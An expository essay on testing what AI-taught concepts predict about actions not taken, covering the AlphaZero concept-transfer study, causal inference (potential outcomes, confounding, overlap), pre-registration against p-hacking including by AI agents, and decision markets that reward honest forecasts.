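# Testing what an AI-taught concept predicts about actions that were never taken

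## What carrying out a plan leaves untested

Some AI systems now outperform the best human experts at particular tasks, and researchers have begun to ask whether people can learn from these systems as well as use them. People often learn a concept, which is a new way of sorting situations that predicts what different actions will do in each one. Such a concept can help people judge plans they could not otherwise follow.

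Anyone who uses an AI-taught concept to choose between actions relies on its predictions about all of them, including the ones they reject. But carrying out the plan shows only the result of the chosen action, so the predictions about the others remain untested. Statisticians study this problem as causal inference, and most of their methods for reducing it come from medicine, economics and the social sciences, where researchers can't go back and try a different action on the same patient or in the same year.

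### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Donald Michie with the idea of judging a learning machine by what it can teach. In 1988 he used the term "ultra-strong" for a machine learner that can pass its findings on to people in a form they can use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of teaching in chess with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, and then tried to teach them to the grandmasters.

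They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps whoever has it to solve a task, and they represent it as a vector (a list of numbers) in the program's internal activations. To find one, they started from a chess position and took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, along with lines that the search had rated lower. They then solved for the vector v that has the smallest total size and still satisfies

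v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) is the program's internal state t moves into the preferred line and z⁻(t) its state at the same depth in a lower-rated one. Keeping the total size small forces most entries of v to zero and strips out irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that whatever they found would be something the program had learned late.

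Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the full program on fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which suggests that the first student's improvement came partly from the concept itself. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts. A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the rest, based on how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reconstruct each concept's vector.

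Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave the players a name or a description for any concept. Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The human test had no counterpart to the student that trained on random positions, so its results can't show whether the players learned the concepts or were only primed.

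An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero had chosen. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same kind of test for machine concepts in general: a person predicts how the machine would classify a new example, and the prediction is compared with the machine's own answer. A high score is evidence that the person has learned the concept, but not that the concept is right about the world, since someone who has perfectly learned a mistaken concept will make the same mistakes as the machine.

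### Why chess is the easy case

In chess the second question can be answered fairly directly, because a rejected move remains available for study. In one of the puzzles a grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero's line instead sends the bishop further along the same diagonal to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then brings it back to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but Black's pawn does not. Later in AlphaZero's line White gives up the queen, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and lost if it is not.

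Anyone with a board can check this by setting up the position, playing one move, putting the pieces back and playing the other. This works because of two properties that Holland named in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Temporal stability means that a move has the same effect today as it would have had yesterday, and causal transience means that trying one move does not affect the trial of the next. Holland's example was a light switch. A person who flicks it on and off feels entitled to say what it does, but the inference would fail if the light had been flickering by itself beforehand.

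Patients do not have these properties. Suppose a health agency's staff have learned from an AI system to recognise a condition called "fragile recovery" among people leaving hospital. The concept comes with four predictions. Of fragile patients, 15% will return to hospital if a nurse visits them at home, and 30% if no nurse does. Of all other patients, 10% will return whether or not a nurse visits. Acting on these predictions, the agency sends nurses to 1,000 fragile patients, and 150 of the patients return to hospital.

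That is exactly the number the concept predicted, and the staff may well feel vindicated. But a sceptic who thinks that home visits do nothing, and that 15% of these patients would have returned anyway, would also predict 150. So could someone who thinks the visits do harm.

| Account | Return rate with a visit | Return rate without a visit | Effect of the visit | Expected returns among 1,000 visited |
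|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI-taught concept | 15% | 30% | −15 points | 150 |
| Visits do nothing | 15% | 15% | none | 150 |
| Visits do harm | 15% | 10% | +5 points | 150 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the concept against the sceptic's account after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two accounts. Those probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Visiting ten thousand more fragile patients would not change them either. The result could still have counted against all three accounts together. With 1,000 patients and a true rate of 15%, chance typically shifts the count by about 11 in either direction, so 250 returns would have refuted all three. But the plan tested only the prediction for fragile patients who get a visit. It left the other three predictions untested, including the 30% prediction,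 on which the case for sending nurses at all depends.

Comparing patients with how they fared before the visits began can badly mislead the staff about what the visits achieved. In Camden, New Jersey, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers sent teams of nurses, social workers and health workers to people with very frequent hospital stays. Among the patients it served, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 patients to either the Coalition's care or usual care. Admissions fell by a similar amount in the usual-care group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients had gone back into hospital, compared with 61.7% of the others. People enter a programme like this when they are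 doing especially badly, and many would have improved without it, a pattern called regression to the mean. The before-and-after result also depended on which earlier period was used. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrolment, the same patients' probability of admission had risen by 29 percentage points.

### Potential outcomes

Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, gave causal inference the framework that it still mostly uses, and Holland set it out in general form. For each patient, write Y(1) for what would happen with a visit and Y(0) for what would happen without one, with the value 1 for a return to hospital and 0 for none. These are the patient's potential outcomes. Both belong to the patient before anyone decides anything. The effect of the visit on that patient is the difference

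Y(1) − Y(0),

which is −1 if the visit prevents a return, +1 if it brings one about, and 0 if it changes nothing. Now let A be 1 if the nurse goes and 0 if she does not. The outcome that the agency records is Y(A): Y(1) for a patient with a visit, Y(0) for a patient without. No patient ever supplies both. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the word he stressed was "observe". The missing outcome may be open to inference, but nobody will see it.

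Averages offer a way round. The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all the fragile patients. The left side needs both outcomes from every patient. The right side needs only two averages, and these can come from different people. Suppose the agency has 2,000 fragile patients and tosses a coin to decide who gets a visit. The coin knows nothing about anyone's prospects, so the thousand or so patients who miss out show roughly what would have happened to the others. If the concept is right, about 300 of them return to hospital; if the sceptic is right, about 150. The Camden trial used its usual-care patients in just this way. As its lead author explained in STAT's *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'* (2020), their results stood in for what would have happened to the programme's patients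 without the programme.

The single case stays out of reach, however large the trial. With a yes-or-no outcome there are four kinds of patient, and quite different mixtures of them produce the same averages:

| Kind of patient | With a visit | Without a visit | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit prevents a return | stays home | returns | 15% | 30% |
| Visit brings about a return | returns | stays home | 0% | 15% |
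| Returns regardless | returns | returns | 15% | 0% |
| Stays home regardless | stays home | stays home | 70% | 55% |

In both mixtures 15% of patients return with a visit and 30% without, so both fit the concept's predictions and no comparison of averages can tell them apart. But if a patient had a visit and stayed at home, the chance that she did so because of the visit is 15 in 85 (about 18%) in mixture A and 30 in 85 (about 35%) in mixture B. Mixture B also includes people who return to hospital because of the visit, while mixture A includes none. Even an agency that has established the average effect beyond doubt therefore cannot tell whether the visit kept a particular patient out of hospital.

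Donna Spiegelman, an epidemiologist whose conference talk is the subject of *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), objects to treating each potential outcome as fixed in advance, because real outcomes depend partly on chance. If she is right, a single case is even harder to learn from. Each patient has two probabilities of returning to hospital, one under each option, and we can't determine either from whether the patient returns within a month.

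### Confounding and overlap

The argument from averages assumed that a coin decided who got a visit. Without one, the patients who got visits may differ from those who did not, and a difference that influences both the action and the outcome is a confounder. Suppose that visits do nothing, and that nurses mostly reach patients who live with family and tend to miss those who live alone. If 15% of the patients living with family and 30% of those living alone return to hospital regardless of visits, the records will show readmission rates close to 15% with a visit and 30% without, just as the concept predicted. In Holland's algebra, when the visit has the same average effect in both groups, the gap in the records equals that effect plus the difference that would have existed between the groups had nobody received a visit. In this example, that difference accounts for the whole gap. A later analysis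 of the Camden data could also be confounded. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reports lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more in the programme. That is a reason not to read the trial as proof that the visits helped nobody. But participation was not decided by a coin, so the finding depends on how well the analysis allowed for differences between willing and unwilling patients.

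Overlap is the requirement that every action under judgement had some chance of being taken in every kind of case. The agency's plan fails this requirement because every fragile patient got a visit, so the records contain no fragile patient without one. Patients who are not fragile cannot stand in for them, because the concept predicts that they respond differently. Visiting almost every fragile patient would be almost as bad. If nurses had failed to reach five of the thousand, the concept would predict one or two returns among those five and the sceptic's account about one, which is too small a difference to decide between them. Methods that reweight old records have the same problem, since their importance weights divide by the probability of the action taken, and an action that nobody has ever taken has no overlap in any kind of case. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal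 effects of religious attendance* notes that overlap is the only standard assumption that researchers can check directly against their data, so they can at least detect when it fails, which they cannot do for confounders that nobody recorded.

### What counts as a visit, and whom it affects

Writing Y(1) for "what would happen with a visit" assumes there is only one such outcome. A nurse might spend ten minutes taking a patient's blood pressure or an hour sorting out her medicines, and if the two lead to different results, Y(1) has no single value. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop within weeks and mothers who go on for months, with or without formula, so the label alone does not determine what the infant will weigh at three months. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* allows versions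 of an action to differ as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to the effect.

Incomplete delivery may well have made a difference in Camden. Patients received 7.6 home visits on average, but half had five or fewer, and about one in nine had none. The Coalition aimed for a home visit within five days of the patient's return and a doctor's appointment within seven, and managed both for 28% of patients. The trial therefore measured the effect of being offered the programme as Camden was able to deliver it. Someone whose concept concerned prompt and repeated visits could fairly say that the trial had not tested it, but only if they had specified "prompt and repeated" beforehand.

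The notation also makes each patient's outcome depend on that patient's own visit and not on other patients' visits. Statisticians usually combine this no-spillover condition with the requirement of a well-defined action and call the pair the "stable unit treatment value assumption". NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* quotes a 1986 definition of it by Rubin. Contagious disease is the textbook violation, but staffing is a more likely one for the agency. Suppose that 20% of fragile patients returned to hospital when all of them could attend a clinic, and that the agency closes the clinic to free its nurses for home visits. It then assigns visits among 2,000 patients by coin toss. Of the 1,000 with visits, 15% return. Of the 1,000 without, who have now lost the clinic as well, 30% return. The comparison shows a benefit of 15 points, in perfect agreement with the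 concept, even though total returns have risen from 400 to 450.

Randomising did not prevent this, because the patients without visits show what happens to someone who misses out while others get visits, and the agency wanted to know what would happen if there were no visits at all. Spiegelman argues that spillovers are no longer hard to model and that researchers need not assume there are none. The post that reports her talk agrees, but adds that untangling them requires reasonable prior assumptions about their size. The agency would also need records of where its nurses had worked before and what happened to the patients they left.

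## Writing a concept's claims down as forecasts

The AI system gave the health agency's staff four percentages, all too vague to be proved wrong. "15% of fragile patients will return to hospital if a nurse visits" doesn't specify who counts as fragile, how soon the nurse must visit, whether a planned operation counts as a return, or how long to track returns. Anyone who decides these points after seeing the results can choose the answers that suit them.

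A testable claim has six parts. For fragile patients, the agency might write:

| Part | The home-visit claim |
|---|---|
| Cases | Patients discharged between January and June who meet the written definition of fragile recovery on the day they leave |
| Action | A nurse visits the patient at home within five days |
| Alternative | Usual care, with the clinic open and no home visit |
| Outcome | An unplanned overnight stay in any hospital |
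| Deadline | 30 days after discharge |
| Forecast | 15% with the action, 30% with the alternative |

For patients who do not meet the definition, the forecast is 10% under both the action and the alternative. The alternative needs as careful a description as the action, so it includes the condition that the clinic stays open.

The forecast also needs a range. If the agency tests the claim on 2,000 fragile patients and visits half of them, the concept predicts a gap of 15 points, and chance will typically shift the measured gap by about 1.8 points. Staff could write down beforehand that a gap between 11 and 19 points would fit the concept, and that a gap below 5 would not justify the nurses' time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which tests forecasting skill inside a strategy game, collects some forecasts as the probability of passing a threshold by a given turn and others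 as five percentiles of the quantity itself. Percentiles show how sure the forecaster is about the size of a result as well as its direction.

### Three claims that sound alike

People can use almost the same words about home visits to make three different claims:

- A conditional claim, P(Y | A), gives the chance of outcome Y among the cases where somebody took action A.
- An interventional claim, P(Y | do(A)), gives the chance of Y if somebody imposed A on every case, whatever would otherwise have decided the matter.
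- A single-case claim concerns what would have happened to one particular patient under the action she did not get.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into these three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

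Conditional and interventional probabilities can differ even when the records are accurate. In the earlier example, visits have no effect, and the return rate is 15% for patients living with family and 30% for those living alone. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, and nurses visit 900 of those living with family but only 100 of those living alone. Then 165 of the 1,000 visited patients return, as do 285 of the 1,000 unvisited ones, so P(return | visit) is 16.5% and P(return | no visit) is 28.5%. But 450 of the 2,000 patients would return whether nurses visited all of them or none, so P(return | do(visit)) and P(return | do(no visit)) are both 22.5%.

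A hospital manager planning beds can use the conditional figures, and ordinary records are enough to check them. The decision to send nurses depends on the interventional figures. To check those, the agency needs either to decide at random whether to send nurses or to have a good argument that confounders do not explain the gap. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by copying a saved game, changing one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and playing both versions forward. Real-world forecasting contests cannot ordinarily score such claims, because only one version of history happens, and organisers often void a conditional forecast when nobody takes the action.

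A trial can set limits on a single-case claim but cannot settle it. Suppose a trial has established the 15% and 30% return rates for fragile patients, and let c be the share who would return with or without a visit. Visits then prevent a return in 30% − c of patients. Since c must be between 0 and 15%, that share lies between 15% and 30%. The two mixtures of patients described earlier are therefore the extremes, and the visit made the difference for between 18% and 35% of the visited patients who stayed at home.

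Narrowing that range requires an assumption. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, list several, including monotonicity, which here means that a visit never causes a return. Monotonicity would fix the answer at 18%, but the trial cannot show that the assumption is true. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that in Pearl's framework, an exact answer for an individual requires a fully specified model of how the outcome comes about.

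### Choosing a rival

"Visits help" is not what the AI system taught the staff, who could have believed it already. Their new claim is that visits help fragile patients and do nothing for others, and they can test it only against an account that predicts something else. Two rivals are worth writing down:

| Account | Fragile, visit | Fragile, no visit | Others, visit | Others, no visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
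| The AI-taught concept | 15% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Visits lower everyone's risk by 7.5 points | 22.5% | 30% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Visits halve everyone's risk | 15% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

If half the patients are fragile, the concept and the 7.5-point account both predict that visits will cut returns from 20% to 12.5% overall, so a trial that reported only the overall result could not distinguish them. The halving account is harder to distinguish from the concept because both make the same prediction for every fragile patient. The halving account also predicts that visits will help fragile patients more, cutting their returns by 15 points compared with 5 for the others. Only results from patients who are not fragile can distinguish the two, and an agency that trusts the concept has no other reason to visit those patients.

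The best rival is usually the rule that people would follow without the concept. If discharge staff already send nurses to everyone over 75, the agency learns most from fragile patients under 75 and from older patients who are not fragile, since the two rules differ on these patients. Good results among fragile 80-year-olds would support both rules equally.

### How many patients the comparison needs

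A difference between two groups' effects is harder to measure than an overall effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the derivation. Take N patients, half of them fragile, with half of each group getting visits, and let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome. The overall effect compares two averages of N/2 patients each, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

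√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The difference between the effects on fragile and other patients involves four averages of N/4 patients each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

With 2,000 patients and the concept's return rates, the standard error is about 1.6 points for the overall effect and twice that, about 3.2 points, for the difference. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so the agency would need four times as many patients, or 8,000, to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

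Whether the agency needs that much precision depends on which rival account it is testing the concept against. The concept predicts a difference of 15 points and the 7.5-point account predicts none, so 2,000 patients would easily be enough to tell them apart. The halving account predicts a difference of 10 points, which is only 5 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, from the concept's prediction. To test the concept against the halving account, the agency would do better to look only at the 1,000 patients who are not fragile. The two predictions for these patients also differ by 5 points, but the standard error is only 1.9 points because it excludes chance variation among fragile patients, for whom both predict the same result.

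Testing subtler concepts takes far larger samples. If the difference between the groups is half the size of the overall effect, detecting it as reliably as the overall effect takes 16 times as many patients. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect would have about a 10% chance of detecting such a difference, and the estimates that reached statistical significance would average more than three times the true size.

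To claim that an effect differs between fragile patients and others, the agency has to test the difference itself. Researchers often infer a difference because the effect is significant among fragile patients and not among the others, but an effect can miss significance in one group just because the estimate is noisy. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this inference among the reasons why so many undersized studies appear to succeed.

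### Fixing the analysis before the outcomes arrive

Even a precise forecast leaves the analyst many choices, such as how to handle patients who die within the 30 days or whom the nurse never finds at home. Many-analyst studies, in which separate teams answer the same question from the same data, measure how much such choices can affect the results. In the best-known study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. It also cites a 2022 study of immigration and public opinion in which the factors the organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation between results unexplained.

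Analysts disagree less often about the direction of an effect than about its size. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced nearly the same estimate as the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts' choices are therefore more likely to shift the concept's percentages than to reverse the direction of an effect, and such shifts matter a good deal when a rival's prediction is only 5 points away.

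AI systems let one person run hundreds of analyses and keep the result they like best. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with AI agents on three datasets. The share supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the instructions explicitly encouraged a search for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, and excluding them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The difference was modest when the instructions only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible. However, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions, so the agency should not rely on neutral wording to prevent this.

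A written specification offers better protection. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the specification a human team had used on the referee data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Researchers who pre-register a study likewise file their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) checked 314 economics articles reporting randomised trials for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it reaches statistical significance. They found no evidence that pre-registration alone reduced p-hacking. Of the 83 pre-registered articles, 44 included a detailed analysis plan, and these showed less of it. This may be because careful researchers are more likely to write plans, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might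 not last if journals made plans compulsory.

Someone also has to compare the finished study with the plan. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found 134 pre-registered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them, the researchers had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, which they review and accept before anyone runs the study. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a comparison in which 56% of Registered Reports failed to support their main hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, but I doubt that this explains so large a gap.

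The agency can go further and file its analysis as a working program, tested on invented outcomes. It must specify every choice before the program can run, whereas a checklist may omit a choice that nobody thought of. Balaji and colleagues found that about a third of 1,120 choices recovered from AI agents' analyses fitted no category on a fixed list.

### Labelling the cases

Staff should decide who is fragile using only what they knew before the nurse set out. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 borderline patients are visited, that visits have no effect, and that 20% of each group return to hospital. A labeller who has seen the outcomes calls 250 patients in each group fragile. If she includes all 100 unvisited patients who returned, because they now look fragile, but labels visited patients at the same rate whether or not they returned, the records will show return rates of 40% without a visit and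 20% with one, a 20-point benefit that doesn't exist. An AI system that labels old cases may introduce the same bias if its training data included their outcomes.

Careful people also misapply clear definitions. Huntington-Klein, Portner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams estimate how a US immigration programme affected full-time work. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points when teams chose their own methods, 4.0 after the organisers specified exactly whom to compare, and 2.4 once they supplied data with the groups already marked. Only 20–25% of teams had applied the written definition exactly. Some errors were as small as including people who arrived at age 16 when the definition covered only those who arrived before 16.

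If a test of the concept fails, the agency therefore needs to know whether the concept was wrong or the staff misapplied it. Two people who label the same patients without seeing each other's answers can help to settle this. Suppose that half the patients are truly fragile, and that each labeller is right with probability q and makes mistakes independently of the other. They will agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of patients, and mislabelling will shrink the measured difference between the groups to (2q − 1) times its true size. If the concept is right and the true difference is 15 points, the agency should find:

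| Labellers agree on | Each is right about | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of patients | 100% | 15 points |
| 82% | 90% | 12 points |
| 68% | 80% | 9 points |
| 58% | 70% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | none |

A measured difference of 6 points would count against the concept if the labellers had agreed on 82% of patients, but if they had agreed on 58%, we would expect that difference even if the concept were correct. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labellers are when one label is rare. If only 5% of patients are fragile, two people who call nobody fragile will agree every time.

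The two labellers may agree closely and still share a mistake, because both may have learned the concept from the same misleading examples. The agency can check for this by comparing their labels with the AI system's. If the predicted difference appears with the system's labels but not with the labellers', the labellers have probably misunderstood the concept. If it appears with neither set, and all the labels agree, the concept is probably wrong.

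When a language model does the labelling, the choice of model and prompt gives the analyst even more freedom. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to a procedure in advance and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This reduces p-hacking but doesn't eliminate it. With four of the six later models tested, at least one setting still produced a p-hacked result.

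### Matching the claim to a method

To test whether visits help fragile patients and not others, the agency has to apply the same method to both groups and compare the effects. The methods it can use depend on how patients came to get visits.

| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How patients who get visits usually fare | Counting outcomes in ordinary records |
| What visits would do for future patients | Choosing at random who gets one, at least some of the time |
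| What visits did for past patients, where the records include the staff's reasons for sending nurses | Reweighting those records |
| What visits did where a lottery or an accident of timing decided who got one | Comparing the people whom chance favoured with those it did not |
| What visits did where a risk score decided, or where some districts started earlier | Comparing patients just either side of the cut-off, or changes across districts |
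| What a single large decision did, such as closing a hospital | Comparison with similar historical cases |
| What an action that nobody has taken would do | Indirect tests only, until somebody tries it |
| Whether a visit kept one particular patient at home | A range from a randomised trial, which only further assumptions can narrow |

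## Choosing at random some of the time

Suppose the agency asks a forecaster how many of next month's fragile patients will return to hospital if nurses visit them, and how many will return if nurses do not. The agency then sends a nurse to every patient. At the end of the month, it can score the first forecast but has to void the second, so the forecaster neither gains nor loses from it, however wrong it was.

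AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on questions whose answers later become known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with people who have exceptional forecasting records. These contests can score only questions whose answers become known, so an AI system could match the professionals on all of them and still be badly wrong about unvisited patients.

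### How the reasons for a choice distort the forecasts

In the earlier example where visits have no effect, 16.5% of visited patients and 28.5% of unvisited ones return to hospital. The difference is due entirely to which patients the nurses visit. A forecaster who knows how the nurses choose patients and wants a good score should forecast those rates, even though they don't show the effect of a visit.

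The economist Robin Hanson calls this decision selection bias. In 1999 he proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on what will happen under each option and the organisation uses the prices to choose. Everyone who bet on the other options gets their money back. His example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a company deciding whether to keep its chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses her, and either $120 or $70, with equal probability, if it keeps her. Traders do not know which of the two it would be, but the board will find out before it decides.

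Given what the traders know, dismissing her is better, because a share would be worth only $95 on average if she stayed. But they also know that the board will keep her only if the shares would then be worth $120. They should therefore pay $120 for a share on condition that she stays and $100 on condition that she goes, and anyone who read those prices as advice would keep her. Hanson designed his own example to make this bias as bad as possible, and found the bias rare across the other cases he plotted.

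In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that the bias can persist even if the organisation promises to do whatever the market favours. Dynomight imagined a market on two coins. Coin A is an ordinary coin with a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and traders know only that this result is heads with a probability of 59% and tails with a probability of 41%. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If somebody discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get her money back.

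Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market with play coins and announced that he would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders quickly bid coin B up to 90%. Prices corrected once the secret was out, but Dynomight proposed a variant in which they might not. Each day there is some chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the secret is revealed. Out of 200 such markets, about 100 would close with the secret intact, and coin B would land heads in 59 of them. In the other 100, the secret would come out first, leading to 59 payouts and 41 refunds. Bets on coin B would therefore stand in 159 markets and pay in 118, so a fair price is 118/159, or about 74 cents. By the same calculation, a coin B with only a 45% chance of heads would trade at about 62 cents,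 still above coin A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both markets would be badly biased, but replies that this happens only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. An organisation can avoid this by announcing when it will decide, letting people with inside information trade, and acting on the prices immediately. If it does not know when it will need to decide, it can run a fresh market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. This works because a trader who expects no more news has no reason to pay over 59 cents for a 59% chance. The Manifold newsletter adds that real traders rarely know the exact odds, or know that a secret will come out on schedule. It also describes a decision market that beat a human opponent 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, though random play could easily have done as well.

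Hanson's remedy suits a board that votes once on an announced date. It suits the health agency much less, because a nurse who reaches a patient's door always learns something the forecaster did not know, and she may then decide to stay an hour or come back another day.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Even when no new information arrives, a forecaster may profit by steering the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company that will invest in whichever of solar and wind energy looks likelier to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her for improving on the previous forecast, measured by the quadratic score

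s(p, o) = 2p(o) − Σ p(o′)²,

where p(o) is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With two outcomes, correcting a forecast from p to the probability q that she believes will gain her 2(q − p)² on average.

If she reports honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she has not changed the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2(1/3)², or about 0.22. She earns more by lying, and the company ends up with the option she thinks is worse.

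Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. "Strictly" means that an honest forecast earns more on average than any other. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the company will certainly reject, they expect the same outcomes from every option it might choose, so any given report has the same expected score for both. The report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, and it cannot match what both believe.

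If every option does have a chance, the company can divide the score by the probability of the option it took. Write d(a) for the probability that it chooses option a, P(a) for the forecast about that option, and Q(a, o) for the probability that the forecaster really gives to outcome o under it. Her score is s(P(a), o)/d(a), and its expected value is

Σₐ d(a) Σₒ Q(a, o) × s(P(a), o)/d(a) = Σₐ Σₒ Q(a, o) × s(P(a), o).

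The d(a) cancels. She expects to earn what she would if the company could try every option and score them all, so she gains nothing by making one of them more likely. In the energy example, the honest report now pays best:

| Report | Expected gain if the company voids the rejected option | Expected gain if it chooses at random and divides by d(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | 0 | +0.22 |
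| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect the questions she is unlikely to mark, unless every question has some chance of being marked and she gives the less likely ones proportionately more weight.

If the agency fixes the probabilities in advance and forecasts cannot influence them, honest forecasts score best even without the division, but only by a little. Suppose nurses skip 5% of patients at random. A forecaster who is wrong by 15 percentage points about unvisited patients loses 0.045 from her score on each of them, which averages about 0.002 over all patients. Dividing by 0.05 brings the average loss back to 0.045, which gives her a reason to think about unvisited patients even though there will be few of them.

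But rare choices are expensive to score. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, the agency multiplies the payment by 20, and at 0.1% it multiplies it by 1,000. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show that the worst-case payment grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero, so the budget sets a minimum probability. If the largest payment before division is $50 and the budget is $1,000, each option needs a probability of at least 5%. Chen, Kash and colleagues also concede that a manager's promise to occasionally hire the slower of two developers is not credible. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes later work by Wang and Pfeiffer that extends the method to markets where forecasters trade assets, but that doesn't make the promise easier to keep. A company can avoid random choice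 by asking a single expert only to recommend an option. It will then get an honest recommendation, but it won't be able to test what she believes about the other options.

### Withholding one visit in twenty

Choosing at random also gives the agency outcomes under the less favoured option, and it needs these to test the concept whether or not it pays forecasters. Hanson suggests that organisations randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise accept. He reasons that occasionally skipping a change that looks good does much less harm than making one that looks bad.

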